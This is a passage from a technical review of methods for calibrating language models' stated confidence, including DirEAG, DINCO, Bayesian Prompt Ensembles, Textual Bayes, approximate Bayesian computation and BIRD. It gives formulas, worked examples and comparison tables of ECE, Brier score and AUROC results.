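where μ is the average stated confidence, d is the standard deviation of the five confidences, and A is the share of the most frequent answer. No factor is above 1, so the result can never exceed the average stated confidence. This suits an overconfident model. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the formula cut its average ECE from 0.30 to 0.13. But GPT-4 was already fairly well calibrated on business ethics questions, and there the ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.093.

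The method also uses the combined confidence to decide which prompt's answer to return, and this reduces accuracy. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.4%, whereas a majority vote over the same five answers reached 66.8% with almost the same ECE.

### Fitting the formula to known answers

Xu, Zhou and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, keep the five prompts but learn from questions with known answers how much each reply should count. Their method first corrects every stated confidence q with a version of Platt scaling:

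corrected q = σ(b + s × ln(q/(1 − q))).

Each prompt has its own shift b, and all five share the slope s, which is always positive.

The corrected confidences then become evidence in a Dirichlet distribution, the distribution that earlier turned answer counts into probabilities. If the five replies contain K different answers, the distribution has K + 1 states: one for each answer and one for "none of these". The counts are

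α(answer) = η/(K + 1) + Σ w × corrected q, summed over the prompts that gave this answer,

α(none of these) = η/(K + 1) + β + γ × Σ w × (1 − corrected q), summed over all five prompts.

Here η is the strength of the prior, w is a weight for each prompt, β is a fixed amount of evidence for "none of these", and γ sets how much the model's doubts add to that evidence. Dividing each count by the sum of all the counts gives the posterior probabilities, and the method returns the generated answer with the highest probability.

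Without the "none of these" state, five identical answers would always get a posterior of 1, even if the model stated 10% confidence each time, because there would be no other possible state. The state also gives the fitting procedure a correct target when all five answers are wrong. The procedure fits the parameters by maximizing the probability of the true state on the labelled questions, with a penalty on large parameter values.

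The last step applies ordinary Platt scaling to the posterior of the chosen answer. The method fits 16 parameters: five shifts, five weights, the shared slope, η, β, γ, and the two for Platt scaling.

### A worked example

Suppose three prompts produce the answer 42 and two produce 36. Let the slope be 0.5, which takes the square root of the odds, and let the shifts double the odds for the very cautious prompt and halve them for the very confident one. (These parameter values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

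| Prompt | Answer | Stated confidence | Corrected odds | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 42 | 0.50 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.67 |
| Cautious | 42 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Neutral | 42 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Confident | 36 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Very confident | 36 | 0.90 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.60 |

With all weights equal to 1, η = 0.6, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the counts are

- 42: 0.2 + 2.08 = 2.28
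- 36: 0.2 + 1.35 = 1.55
- None of these: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.57 = 1.18

The posteriors are 0.455, 0.309 and 0.236, so the method returns 42. If the last correction has a slope of 2 and a shift of 0.5, the final confidence is 0.53. SteerConf's formula would give 0.40.

If all five prompts had instead produced 42 with a stated confidence of 0.9, the posterior would be 0.78 and the final confidence 0.95. The last correction raises confidence much more for unanimous answers than for divided ones, and this difference matters a great deal in the experiments.

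DirEAG adds up the evidence from the replies instead of multiplying it as CGES does, so a repeated mistake inflates the posterior much less. Adding counts is the Bayesian update for an unknown frequency, such as how often a model gives each answer. But the correct answer is a single fact about the question, and no likelihood for the replies leads to these sums. Multiplying η, β and every weight by ten would leave all the posteriors unchanged, so the labelled answers can't determine how concentrated the Dirichlet distribution should be. In practice, this part of the method works as a smoothed, weighted vote, and Xu and colleagues call it an approximate evidence model.

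### Results on arithmetic problems

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard. They fitted the parameters separately for each model and dataset, and never tested them on the questions used to fit them. For GSM8K, they fitted the parameters on the official training set. For the other two datasets, they split the questions into five parts and tested on each part after fitting on the other four.

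For Qwen on GSM8K, the ECE was 0.215 for a single stated confidence, 0.028 for DirEAG and 0.017 for self-consistency with five samples. Self-consistency was also more accurate, at 92.7% against 89.1%. In the other eight settings, no method had a lower ECE than DirEAG. On GSMHard, Qwen's ECE was 0.213 with self-consistency and 0.056 with DirEAG.

These are averages over the nine settings:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
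|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 59.9% | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.597 |
| Self-consistency | 66.7% | 0.130 | 0.153 | 0.778 |
| Average of the five stated confidences | 67.1% | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.817 |
| SteerConf | 60.3% | 0.092 | 0.136 | 0.846 |
| DirEAG | 66.9% | 0.039 | 0.121 | 0.827 |

SteerConf has the highest AUROC, possibly in part because it returns worse answers. When its combined confidence is very low, it returns the answer from a cautious prompt. Any errors this causes are therefore on questions with low confidence, where they are easy to detect. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on GPT-3.5, choosing the answer by majority vote instead raised accuracy by five points and lowered AUROC from 0.751 to 0.721.

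The ECE column is not a fair comparison because only DirEAG was fitted to known answers. The other methods' scores were not corrected.

### Counting with the same correction

Xu and colleagues' ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time, comes closer to a fair test. One version keeps the "none of these" state and the last correction but ignores the stated confidences, so each reply adds only its prompt's weight to the count for its answer. Another uses the stated confidences but leaves out the last correction.

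| Version | ECE, Qwen on GSM8K | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with the last correction | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.817 |
| Stated confidence, without the last correction | 0.428 | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.828 |
| Full DirEAG | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.121 | 0.827 |

Almost all of the calibration comes from the last correction. Without it, the posterior for Qwen on GSM8K was worse calibrated than the single stated confidence the method was supposed to improve. Simple counting with the correction did as well as the full method on average and had a lower ECE in four of the nine settings.

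The uncorrected posteriors were mostly too low. Qwen got 89% of the GSM8K problems right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.11 of the 0.428 calibration error. Xu and colleagues say that a posterior measures an answer's support relative to the other states for the same question, which needn't match how often such answers are right across questions. That doesn't fully explain the size of the gap, because fitting maximises log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule, and a well-fitted model shouldn't be this far off. The penalty on large parameters may have held the posteriors down, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

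ECE might not show a benefit from the stated confidences, since a constant forecast can have an ECE of 0. Xu and colleagues checked for this by comparing DirEAG with a constant confidence equal to its accuracy in each setting. DirEAG had a better Brier score in all nine settings, by 0.021 to 0.086, so its probabilities distinguish between questions. But the counting version improves on its own constant by nearly as much, 0.054 on average compared with 0.055 for full DirEAG.

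The stated confidences improved the Brier score in six of the nine settings, though usually by very little, and made it slightly worse for Mistral on GSM8K. For Gemma on GSMHard, they improved the Brier score from 0.183 to 0.168 and raised AUROC from 0.784 to 0.827. They also had little effect on the choice of answer, with average accuracy rising from 66.5% to 66.9%.

None of the ablations removes the "none of these" state, so its contribution is unknown. The state's average probability was higher when all five answers were wrong than when the returned answer was right, which is encouraging. But Xu and colleagues don't report whether that probability is calibrated.

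### What fitting can do alone

Recalibrating with labelled answers can produce a low ECE without multiple prompts or a Dirichlet distribution. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applied Platt scaling to a single stated confidence from small models, fitting on half of the questions and testing on the other half. On two sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.008 for Llama 3.2 3B (PopQA) and from 0.555 to 0.016 for Qwen2.5-3B (NQOpen). *BAS* (2026) reports that isotonic regression typically reduced ECE from 60–90% to low single digits on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions designed to be hard for leading models.

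The corrected confidences may not be useful despite these low figures. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling often cut the paper's version of ECE from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but it tended to compress the confidences into a narrow range near the base rate, and the Brier scores stayed high.

Asking several times mainly improves discrimination. In Xu and colleagues' tests, AUROC was 0.597 for one stated confidence and 0.817 for counting five answers. Adding the stated confidences to the counts raised it by only 0.01. The plain average of the five stated confidences also had an AUROC of 0.817, so Platt scaling of that average might do about as well as DirEAG. The paper doesn't include this comparison, which would be the most informative one.

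Using the stated confidences may also give finer control over which answers to accept. Five answers can agree or disagree in only seven patterns, from all the same to all different, so a pure count offers few thresholds. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on yes-or-no classification and found that a single stated confidence had a median of six usable thresholds. Asking ten specific sub-questions about each case and combining the replies with fitted weights raised the median to 228.

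More thresholds didn't improve the ranking, however. Sun and colleagues also combined the replies to ten rewordings of the original question, using fitted weights, and this ranked cases better than a single stated confidence in only 9 of 25 pairings of model and dataset. The gains were mostly in weaker models. Combining replies often helped when accuracy was below about 85% and tended to hurt when it was above about 90%. Xu and colleagues tested three models, all small by current standards, so their results may overstate the gain from a leading model.

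### Labels and transfer

Xu and colleagues didn't test how many labelled questions DirEAG needs. Ma and colleagues fitted simpler corrections on the same three datasets, and the hardest dataset needed the fewest labelled questions. These corrections learn from confident mistakes, and a random sample of hard questions contains more of them. If a model gets 89% of its questions right, 50 labelled answers will include only five or six errors, which is very little information for fitting 16 parameters.

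The DirEAG experiments fitted the parameters separately for each setting, so there is no evidence that the parameters transfer to another model or dataset. DirEAG's last step is the same kind of correction that often transferred badly in Ma and colleagues' tests.

The experiments also used only problems with numerical answers, where it is easy to check whether two replies match. Xu and colleagues avoided the newest models because they might make too few mistakes on standard arithmetic to fit or test a correction. They suggest using harder benchmarks for stronger models.

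### Asking about the alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) introduce DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence) in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. The method needs no labelled answers and works on free text. They start from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that a model's confidences in competing answers to a multiple-choice question can add up to far more than 100%. They attribute this to what they call suggestibility, meaning that a model tends to accept whatever claim the prompt presents when it has little information about the subject.

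One of their examples asks how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered 2 and stated a confidence of 100%. In separate prompts, it also stated 100% for seven of nine alternatives and 80% for the other two. The confidences added up to about 9.6, so DINCO divides the original 100% by 9.6 and gets 0.10. (The correct answer was 3.)

The division makes sense if suggestibility multiplies the confidence in every competing answer by about the same factor. If the model's underlying confidences add up to 1, then the sum of its stated confidences is that factor. The full formula is

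normalised confidence = c / max(1, c + Σ u × v × c′),

where c is the confidence in the main answer and c′ is the confidence in an alternative. The weights u and v come from a small language model that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The weight u is low for an alternative that repeats another one, and v is low for an alternative that doesn't contradict the main answer. Without these weights, "12 years" and "twelve years" would count as two rivals. Removing them raised the ECE of the normalised confidence for Qwen3-8B from 0.171 to 0.358 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

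The model has to judge each alternative in a separate prompt. If it rated them all in one reply, it could make the numbers add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which would hide the suggestibility.

Like DirEAG's "none of these" state, the max(1, …) in the formula can leave some probability for unlisted answers. If a model assigns 0.3 to its answer and a total of 0.2 to the alternatives, the confidence stays at 0.3 and half of the probability remains for unlisted answers. But once the total exceeds 1, the listed answers share all of the probability, whereas DirEAG always reserves some for unlisted ones.

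DINCO's final confidence is the average of the normalised confidence and the share of sampled answers that match the main answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO, using five alternatives and five samples, with self-consistency using ten samples. Across four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, DINCO had an average ECE of 0.110 and an average AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.209 and 0.772 for self-consistency. For Qwen3-8B, self-consistency did not match DINCO even with 100 samples.

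With larger models on SimpleQA, the results depended on access to token probabilities, which help generate the alternatives and measure confidence in them.

| Method | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| DINCO, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| DINCO, with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

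The text-only version was better calibrated than self-consistency for both models but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4.1 the two effects cancelled out, with Brier scores of 0.251 and 0.252. Users without token probabilities, who depend most on stated confidence, therefore gain much less from the method.

DINCO and DirEAG have not been compared directly. DINCO has the advantage when there are no labelled answers, and its gains can't come from fitting to outcomes. But it can only detect overconfidence when the model is also overconfident in alternative answers. If a model is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia and rejects Canberra and Melbourne, its confidences add up to about 1, its samples all agree, and DINCO leaves the wrong answer with a confidence close to 1.

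## Averaging over the wording of the prompt

SteerConf's prompts push a model's stated confidence up or down, but rewordings that should make no difference can also change a probability. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, wrote 15 versions of a prompt that asks whether an input containing an image is safe or unsafe. They read the probability of "unsafe" from the token probabilities of seven open models on two benchmarks. The standard deviation of the 15 probabilities for one input averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The models also made more mistakes on the inputs whose probabilities varied most across the prompts.

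A user who tries only one wording never sees this spread, and its size depends on the task. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave language models five wordings of the same grading instructions, with almost no sampling randomness. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Repeating one prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across wordings, the average was 0.69 for judging whether evidence supports an answer, but only 0.26 for judging the overall quality of a reply in a conversation. Human raters who received the same rewordings reached 0.80.

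The effects were smaller in other tests. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, lowered the accuracy of three GPT models by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Individual answers can still change in both directions when the average is stable. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrases were largely harmless, but that reordering the same evidence was not. Averaging over paraphrases alone would miss the variation caused by the order of the evidence.

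### A weighted average

The Bayesian approach treats the choice of prompt as an unknown. Each prompt a gets a weight, its posterior probability given some labelled data D, and the final probability of an answer y to a question x is the weighted average of the outputs:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(a | D) × P(y | x, a).

Suppose an answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 under three prompts with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.54 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.74, whereas the unweighted average is 0.57.

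The weights come from Bayes' rule. For example, three prompts could start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.15 to the right answer on one labelled question. Dividing each probability by their sum, 1.5, gives the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Averaging the prompts' outputs, even with equal weights, is guaranteed to improve on picking a prompt at random. For any question, the squared error of the average equals the prompts' average squared error minus the variance of their outputs. In the example, the variance is 0.082. If the answer is right, the prompts' squared errors average 0.270 and the squared error of the averaged probability is 0.188. If the answer is wrong, the figures are 0.403 and 0.321. The average can still have a larger error than the best prompt.

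If the wordings mean the same thing, the correct probability is the same for all of them, so at most one of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 can be correct. The outputs' average squared distance from the correct value is at least their variance, 0.082. Disagreement between equivalent wordings therefore proves that the model is making errors, but a model can also make errors without disagreeing, by giving the same wrong probability for every wording.

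### Bayesian Prompt Ensembles

Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, prove a related bound and learn the weights from a small labelled set. They use variational inference, which replaces a posterior that is hard to compute with the closest distribution of a simpler kind. For a fixed list of prompts, this means choosing the weights w that maximise

Σ w × L − Σ w ln w,

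where L is the sum of the log probabilities that a prompt gave to the correct labels. The first term favors prompts that predicted the labels well, and the second favors even weights.

This maximum has an exact solution, in which each weight is proportional to e^L, as in Bayes' rule with equal priors. Without labelled data the weights are equal, and as the data grow, all the weight moves to the prompt with the highest likelihood. This can happen quickly. If one prompt's log probability for the correct label averages 0.1 higher per question than another's, its weight is about 148 times as large after 50 questions.

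Tonolini and colleagues ran 100 experiments, covering ten text classification tasks and five open models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Each experiment used five prompts and 50 labelled examples. The last two columns count the experiments in which a method was the best or not significantly different from the best.

| Method | Average change in ECE | Best or tied, ECE | Best or tied, Brier score |
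|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | – | 42 | 27 |
| Equal weights | −20.0% | 55 | 36 |
| Prompt with the highest accuracy | −26.3% | 62 | 65 |
| Bayesian Prompt Ensembles | −32.1% | 83 | 96 |

Most of these were ties, and the method had a significantly better Brier score than every alternative in only 17 experiments. It also left some large errors, such as an ECE of 0.260 for MPT-30B on film reviews, down from 0.375. Part of its advantage over the single prompt may come from judging prompts by likelihood, since the researchers picked that single prompt by its accuracy on just 50 examples. With only five labelled examples, the learned weights did worse than equal weights on one of three datasets.

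One set of weights may also not suit every input. In *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better of two generated images. Its choices were slightly worse with the original method than with equal weights. They therefore grouped images by visual similarity and learned separate weights for each group. This cut ECE by 36% relative to equal weights and raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 1.8%.

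### Many prompts or one corrected prompt

With enough labelled data, the posterior settles on a single prompt, even if a mixture would predict better. Weng and colleagues' results suggest that a mixture often does. They used log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label), for which lower is better. The plain average of 15 prompts had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 pairings of model and benchmark, even though they chose that prompt using the test labels. They didn't test learned weights, such as those from a Bayesian posterior.

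Labelled data can instead be used to correct the confidence obtained from one prompt. The researchers used 8,109 labelled images from one benchmark to choose a prompt together with a correction such as Platt scaling. They fitted a correction to the 15-prompt average in the same way, then tested the two methods on new images from that benchmark and on a different benchmark.

| Method | Calls per input | Log loss, same benchmark | ECE, same benchmark | Log loss, other benchmark | ECE, other benchmark |
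|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, uncorrected | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| One prompt, corrected | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Average, corrected | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |

On familiar data, one corrected prompt did better than averaging, with a fifteenth of the calls. On the other benchmark, the corrected average had a lower log loss than the corrected single prompt for six of the seven models. But a constant forecast equal to the share of unsafe images in the first benchmark had a log loss of 0.685 on that second benchmark, so the corrected single prompt was barely better than ignoring the image.

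### Textual Bayes

Bayesian Prompt Ensembles can only assign weights to the prompts on its list. *Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) treats any text as a possible prompt and samples from the posterior over all possible prompts.

To specify the prior, the user describes in ordinary prose what a good prompt should contain, such as the purpose of the task, guidelines for solving it and the format of the output. The prior probability p(θ) of a prompt θ is the probability that a language model would write θ when given this description and instructed to write a prompt that satisfies it.

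The likelihood measures how well the prompt works on labelled examples. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answers when it uses the prompt:

p(D | θ) = Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ).

The posterior is proportional to p(θ) × p(D | θ). Nobody can add this up over every possible text, so the researchers use Metropolis–Hastings, a sampling algorithm that only needs to compare two prompts at a time:

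1. Start with a prompt θ, in these tests a generic instruction to answer the question and think step by step.
2. Have a language model propose a revised prompt θ′. The researchers use TextGrad, in which a model writes criticism of a prompt and then revises the prompt to address it.
3. Accept θ′ with the probability given below. Otherwise keep θ and count it again.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The acceptance probability is

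min(1, [p(θ′) p(D | θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [p(θ) p(D | θ) q(θ′ | θ)]),

where q(θ′ | θ) is the probability of proposing θ′ from θ. The q terms correct for the proposing model's own habits, because otherwise the sampler would visit some prompts too often just because the model likes to write them. Suppose θ′ has half the prior probability of θ and three times the likelihood, and that the model is 0.4 times as likely to propose the step back as the step forward. The ratio is 0.5 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the sampler accepts θ′ 60% of the time.

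In the long run, the sampler visits each prompt in proportion to its posterior probability. If the three prompts from the earlier example were the only ones, ten samples would include the first about six times, so a plain average over the samples would weight each prompt by roughly its posterior probability.

The experiments only approximate this. Ross and colleagues estimated each likelihood from one labelled example and one chain of reasoning. They took the probabilities from an open Llama-based model because closed models may not provide them. They then raised each estimate to a power tuned for the dataset, which was 10 for one dataset and 100 for the other two. With a power of 100, a single example can decide the outcome. If its correct answer has a probability of 0.9 under the new prompt and 0.8 under the old one, the likelihood ratio is about 130,000. They acknowledge that their approximations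 make the samples deviate from the true posterior.

### Results for Textual Bayes

The tests used 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024), 100 SimpleQA questions and 100 questions about scientific papers (QASPER). GPT-4o answered the first two sets and GPT-4o mini the third. The sampler ran for 60 steps on the first two and 20 on the third, and the researchers kept ten prompts spread along each run. Each prompt produced one answer. The confidence was calculated by self-consistency over the ten answers, which were grouped by meaning where needed. The four baselines also produced ten answers per question, and all figures are averages over ten runs.

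| Method | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | QASPER accuracy | QASPER ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | 12.6% | 0.211 | 43.7% | 0.187 | 43.7% | 0.285 |
| Varying the system message | 7.2% | 0.197 | 47.3% | 0.184 | 59.7% | 0.239 |
| One fixed prompt | 9.0% | 0.315 | 47.8% | 0.180 | 56.5% | 0.262 |
| Final TextGrad prompt | 11.9% | 0.274 | 46.6% | 0.177 | 58.8% | 0.216 |
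| Textual Bayes | 15.0% | 0.220 | 48.6% | 0.154 | 60.9% | 0.177 |

Textual Bayes had the highest accuracy on all three sets and the lowest ECE on two. The clearest gain in calibration was on QASPER. Two simpler methods had slightly lower ECEs on AIME, but an ECE from 30 problems is very noisy. The difference between 15.0% and 9.0% accuracy on AIME is also less than two problems.

Averaging over prompts can lower confidence in a wrong answer even if no prompt produces the right one. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked for the 2011 population of the English village of Lesbury, which was 1,007. With the TextGrad prompt, seven out of ten answers were 1,154. With the prompts from Textual Bayes, four out of ten were 1,154 and the rest varied, so confidence in that wrong answer fell from 0.7 to 0.4.

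Confidence should also be low when a question is unanswerable. Ross and colleagues removed the relevant passage from some QASPER questions and measured how well confidence separated the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones. Textual Bayes had an AUROC of 0.779, only slightly above the 0.766 from varying the system message.

It is hard to tell how much the Bayesian part contributes. The TextGrad baseline drew all ten answers from its final prompt, so Textual Bayes differed from it both in using several prompts and in being able to reject proposals. A baseline that kept ten TextGrad prompts and accepted every proposal would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one. The comparison also omits Brier scores.

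### Simulating the case instead of choosing the label

Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, put the posterior over the possible labels instead of the prompts. Approximate Bayesian computation, or ABC, is for problems where nobody can calculate a likelihood but it is easy to simulate data. To diagnose a patient from a written description, the method:

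1. picks a possible diagnosis at random;
2. has a language model write a patient description for it;
3. measures the distance between this text and the real description, using a separate model that turns texts into vectors;
4. accepts the diagnosis if the distance is below a threshold.

After many rounds, each diagnosis's share of the acceptances is its posterior probability. If the model writes 100 descriptions for each of three conditions, and 30, 8 and 2 of them are close enough to be accepted, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The acceptance rate stands in for the likelihood. A second version, which tightens the threshold over several rounds, gave very similar results.

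The researchers tested six small models on 300 synthetic cases of three oral conditions and on a public set of symptom descriptions with six diagnoses. For one baseline they used the token probabilities of the answer options, and for the other they prompted the model for its best guesses with a probability for each. The table compares the first baseline with the simpler version of ABC for three of the models.

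| Model | Cases | Accuracy, token probability | Accuracy, ABC | Brier score, token probability | Brier score, ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Oral | 77.6% | 96.0% | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Oral | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Oral | 98.6% | 90.0% | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | Symptoms | 63.1% | 82.2% | 0.100 | 0.053 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Symptoms | 70.8% | 80.5% | 0.079 | 0.060 |
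| Llama 3.1 8B | Symptoms | 54.8% | 84.0% | 0.095 | 0.041 |

Stated probabilities did much worse, with Brier scores between 0.280 and 0.320 for these models on the oral cases. ABC usually improved on token probabilities, but it doubled Llama's Brier score on the oral cases. Only ABC used OpenAI's large embedding model to compare texts, so some of its gain in accuracy may come from that model.

The paper describes the ABC probabilities as well calibrated, but they look overconfident on the symptom cases. Mistral's posteriors had an average entropy of 0.08 bits, which implies an average confidence of at least 2^−0.08, or 94.6%. Its accuracy was 82.2%, so confidence exceeded accuracy by at least 12 points. The reported ECE of 0.071 is smaller than this gap, so it can't be the usual ECE for the chosen answer. It may be an average over all six diagnoses, most of which correctly get a probability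 near 0.

Sharma and colleagues also describe a case where the method should fail. Two conditions may share most symptoms and differ in one rare sign. If the generated descriptions never mention that sign, the posterior can't separate the conditions, even if the real description includes it.

### Cost in model calls

With five prompts and 50 labelled examples, Bayesian Prompt Ensembles needs 250 calls to learn its weights and then five per question. It also needs token probabilities. If the model returns only text, the user must estimate them by sampling several answers from each prompt.

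Textual Bayes needs more computation at the start because every step of its sampler involves criticising, revising and scoring a prompt. The sampler runs once per task, and each new question then requires generating ten answers, as many as the baselines used. ABC takes hundreds of calls for each new case, unless the user builds a library of descriptions in advance and compares new cases with it.

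Averaging over a few prompts gives much of the benefit of averaging over many. In Weng and colleagues' tests, a typical set of three prompts recovered 60% of the improvement in log loss from using all 15, and a set of seven recovered 83%. Subasic and colleagues aggregated selectively and reached 86% of the robustness of five prompts with about twice the computation of one.

### When every wording gives the same error

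A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest probabilities being averaged. If the model assigns a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 under every prompt, the average is 0.9 whatever the weights. As with errors that repeat across samples, adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* measures how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 give consistent but wrong answers. The researchers altered questions from four financial datasets in ten ways, including paraphrasing, translation and reordering the options, with three variants for each. They scored the consistency of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. For paraphrases alone, that figure was 69%.

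High consistency was still evidence of a right answer, though weak. Consistency was at least 0.8 for 92.5% of right answers and 60.2% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. As with repeated samples, disagreement was much stronger evidence of a wrong answer, and consistency below 0.8 divided the odds of being right by more than five.

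## Asking the model for likelihoods instead of answers

Another approach asks the model to assess each piece of evidence instead of answering the question or a reworded version of it. Given a news article, for example, the model estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the article would be to appear if the answer were yes than if it were no. A fixed formula then multiplies explicit prior odds by these ratios and converts the result to a probability.

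Suppose 30% of companies in a certain position announce a merger within a year. One article about a particular company is three times as likely to appear if a merger is coming, and another is twice as likely. The posterior odds are

(0.30/0.70) × 3 × 2 = 2.57,

which is a probability of 0.72.

The model never states this probability, so its tendency to write 95 for most questions can't affect the result directly. A user can inspect every number, change the prior, or delete an article and recalculate. But the accuracy of the result still depends on the prior, the ratios and the assumption that the articles are conditionally independent.

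### BIRD

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, use this approach for decisions with two possible outcomes, such as whether to build a charging station at a given site. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes ten sentences for each outcome, describing situations that would make it more likely, and summarises them as factors with a few possible values. Traffic might be a factor, with the values "busy road" and "quiet road". The method drops factors that favor neither outcome.
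2. The method draws 128 random combinations in which every factor has a value. The model rates the outcome for each combination on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a fixed table converts the ratings to 0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100%.
3. A fitting procedure finds a probability p for each factor value, so that the formula below reproduces the ratings as closely as possible.
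4. For a new case, the model decides which factor values the description implies, and the formula gives the probability.

The formula is

P(outcome | all factor values) = Π p / (Π p + Π (1 − p)).

This is Bayes' rule with a prior of 50%. Each factor value multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), so a value with p = 0.75 acts as a likelihood ratio of 3. The approach relies on models being better at roughly judging complete descriptions than at giving exact probabilities for incomplete ones. Fitting a few parameters to 128 ratings also averages out some of the individual errors.

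Most real descriptions leave some factors out. BIRD gives every value of a missing factor equal weight and averages the results. Suppose a site has two known factor values, with p = 0.75 and p = 0.6. Together they give odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, or a probability of 0.82. A third factor is unknown and could have p = 0.75 or p = 0.25. The probability would be 0.93 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, so BIRD returns the average, 0.77. If the factors were independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule would leave out the missing one and give 0.82, so BIRD's averaging is more cautious than Bayes' rule with the same numbers.

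### What the human evaluation measured

To test the probabilities, Feng and colleagues used 350 pairs of conditions from a commonsense dataset. Both conditions in a pair favored the same outcome, and human annotators judged which favored it more, or whether they favored it equally. Each method gave a probability for each condition separately, and the researchers checked whether the order of the two probabilities matched the annotators' judgment. The score is an F1 computed over all pairs together, which here equals the share of pairs a method got right.

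| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated probabilities after reasoning | 0.289 |
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| GPT-4, comparing the two conditions directly | 0.540 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1 70B, p fixed at 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 | 0.568 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1 70B, p fitted | 0.588 |

GPT-4's stated probabilities did worse than guessing, probably because it often gave both conditions the same number, whereas the annotators called only 12% of the pairs equal. It did much better when shown both conditions at once, so it could often tell which was stronger but didn't express that difference when it gave each condition its own probability.

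Most of BIRD's gain comes from splitting the judgement into factors. The version with fixed values scores 0.02 below the fitted version, even though it only needs the model to identify which outcome each factor value supports, not to rate complete combinations.

This evaluation doesn't test calibration. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues asked seven annotators for absolute probabilities, and the annotators couldn't agree. The researchers therefore tested only the order of the probabilities, and they had no outcomes to compare them with. Converting "very likely" to 100% instead of 90% could greatly affect calibration but hardly affect this test.

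BIRD's decisions were about as accurate as those made by a vote over several chains of reasoning. With Llama 3.1, BIRD was 1.5 to 1.7 points more accurate on all three datasets. With Llama 2, it was 2.4 points more accurate on one dataset and 2.8 and 4.8 points less accurate on the other two. These figures exclude cases where the model couldn't match the description to any factor.

### LEAP

BIRD's factors come from the model's general knowledge. A forecasting system usually has documents instead, which an agent has found by searching the web. The system typically puts them all in one prompt and asks for a forecast. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead makes separate model calls for each document.

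LEAP first sets a prior. For a quantity with a reliable history, such as a share price, it computes the prior from past values. Otherwise it prompts the model for a prior without giving it any evidence, or falls back on a neutral one. It then makes a separate call to the model for each item of evidence, giving it only the question and that item. The model labels how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer, and LEAP uses a fixed table to convert these labels into likelihoods.

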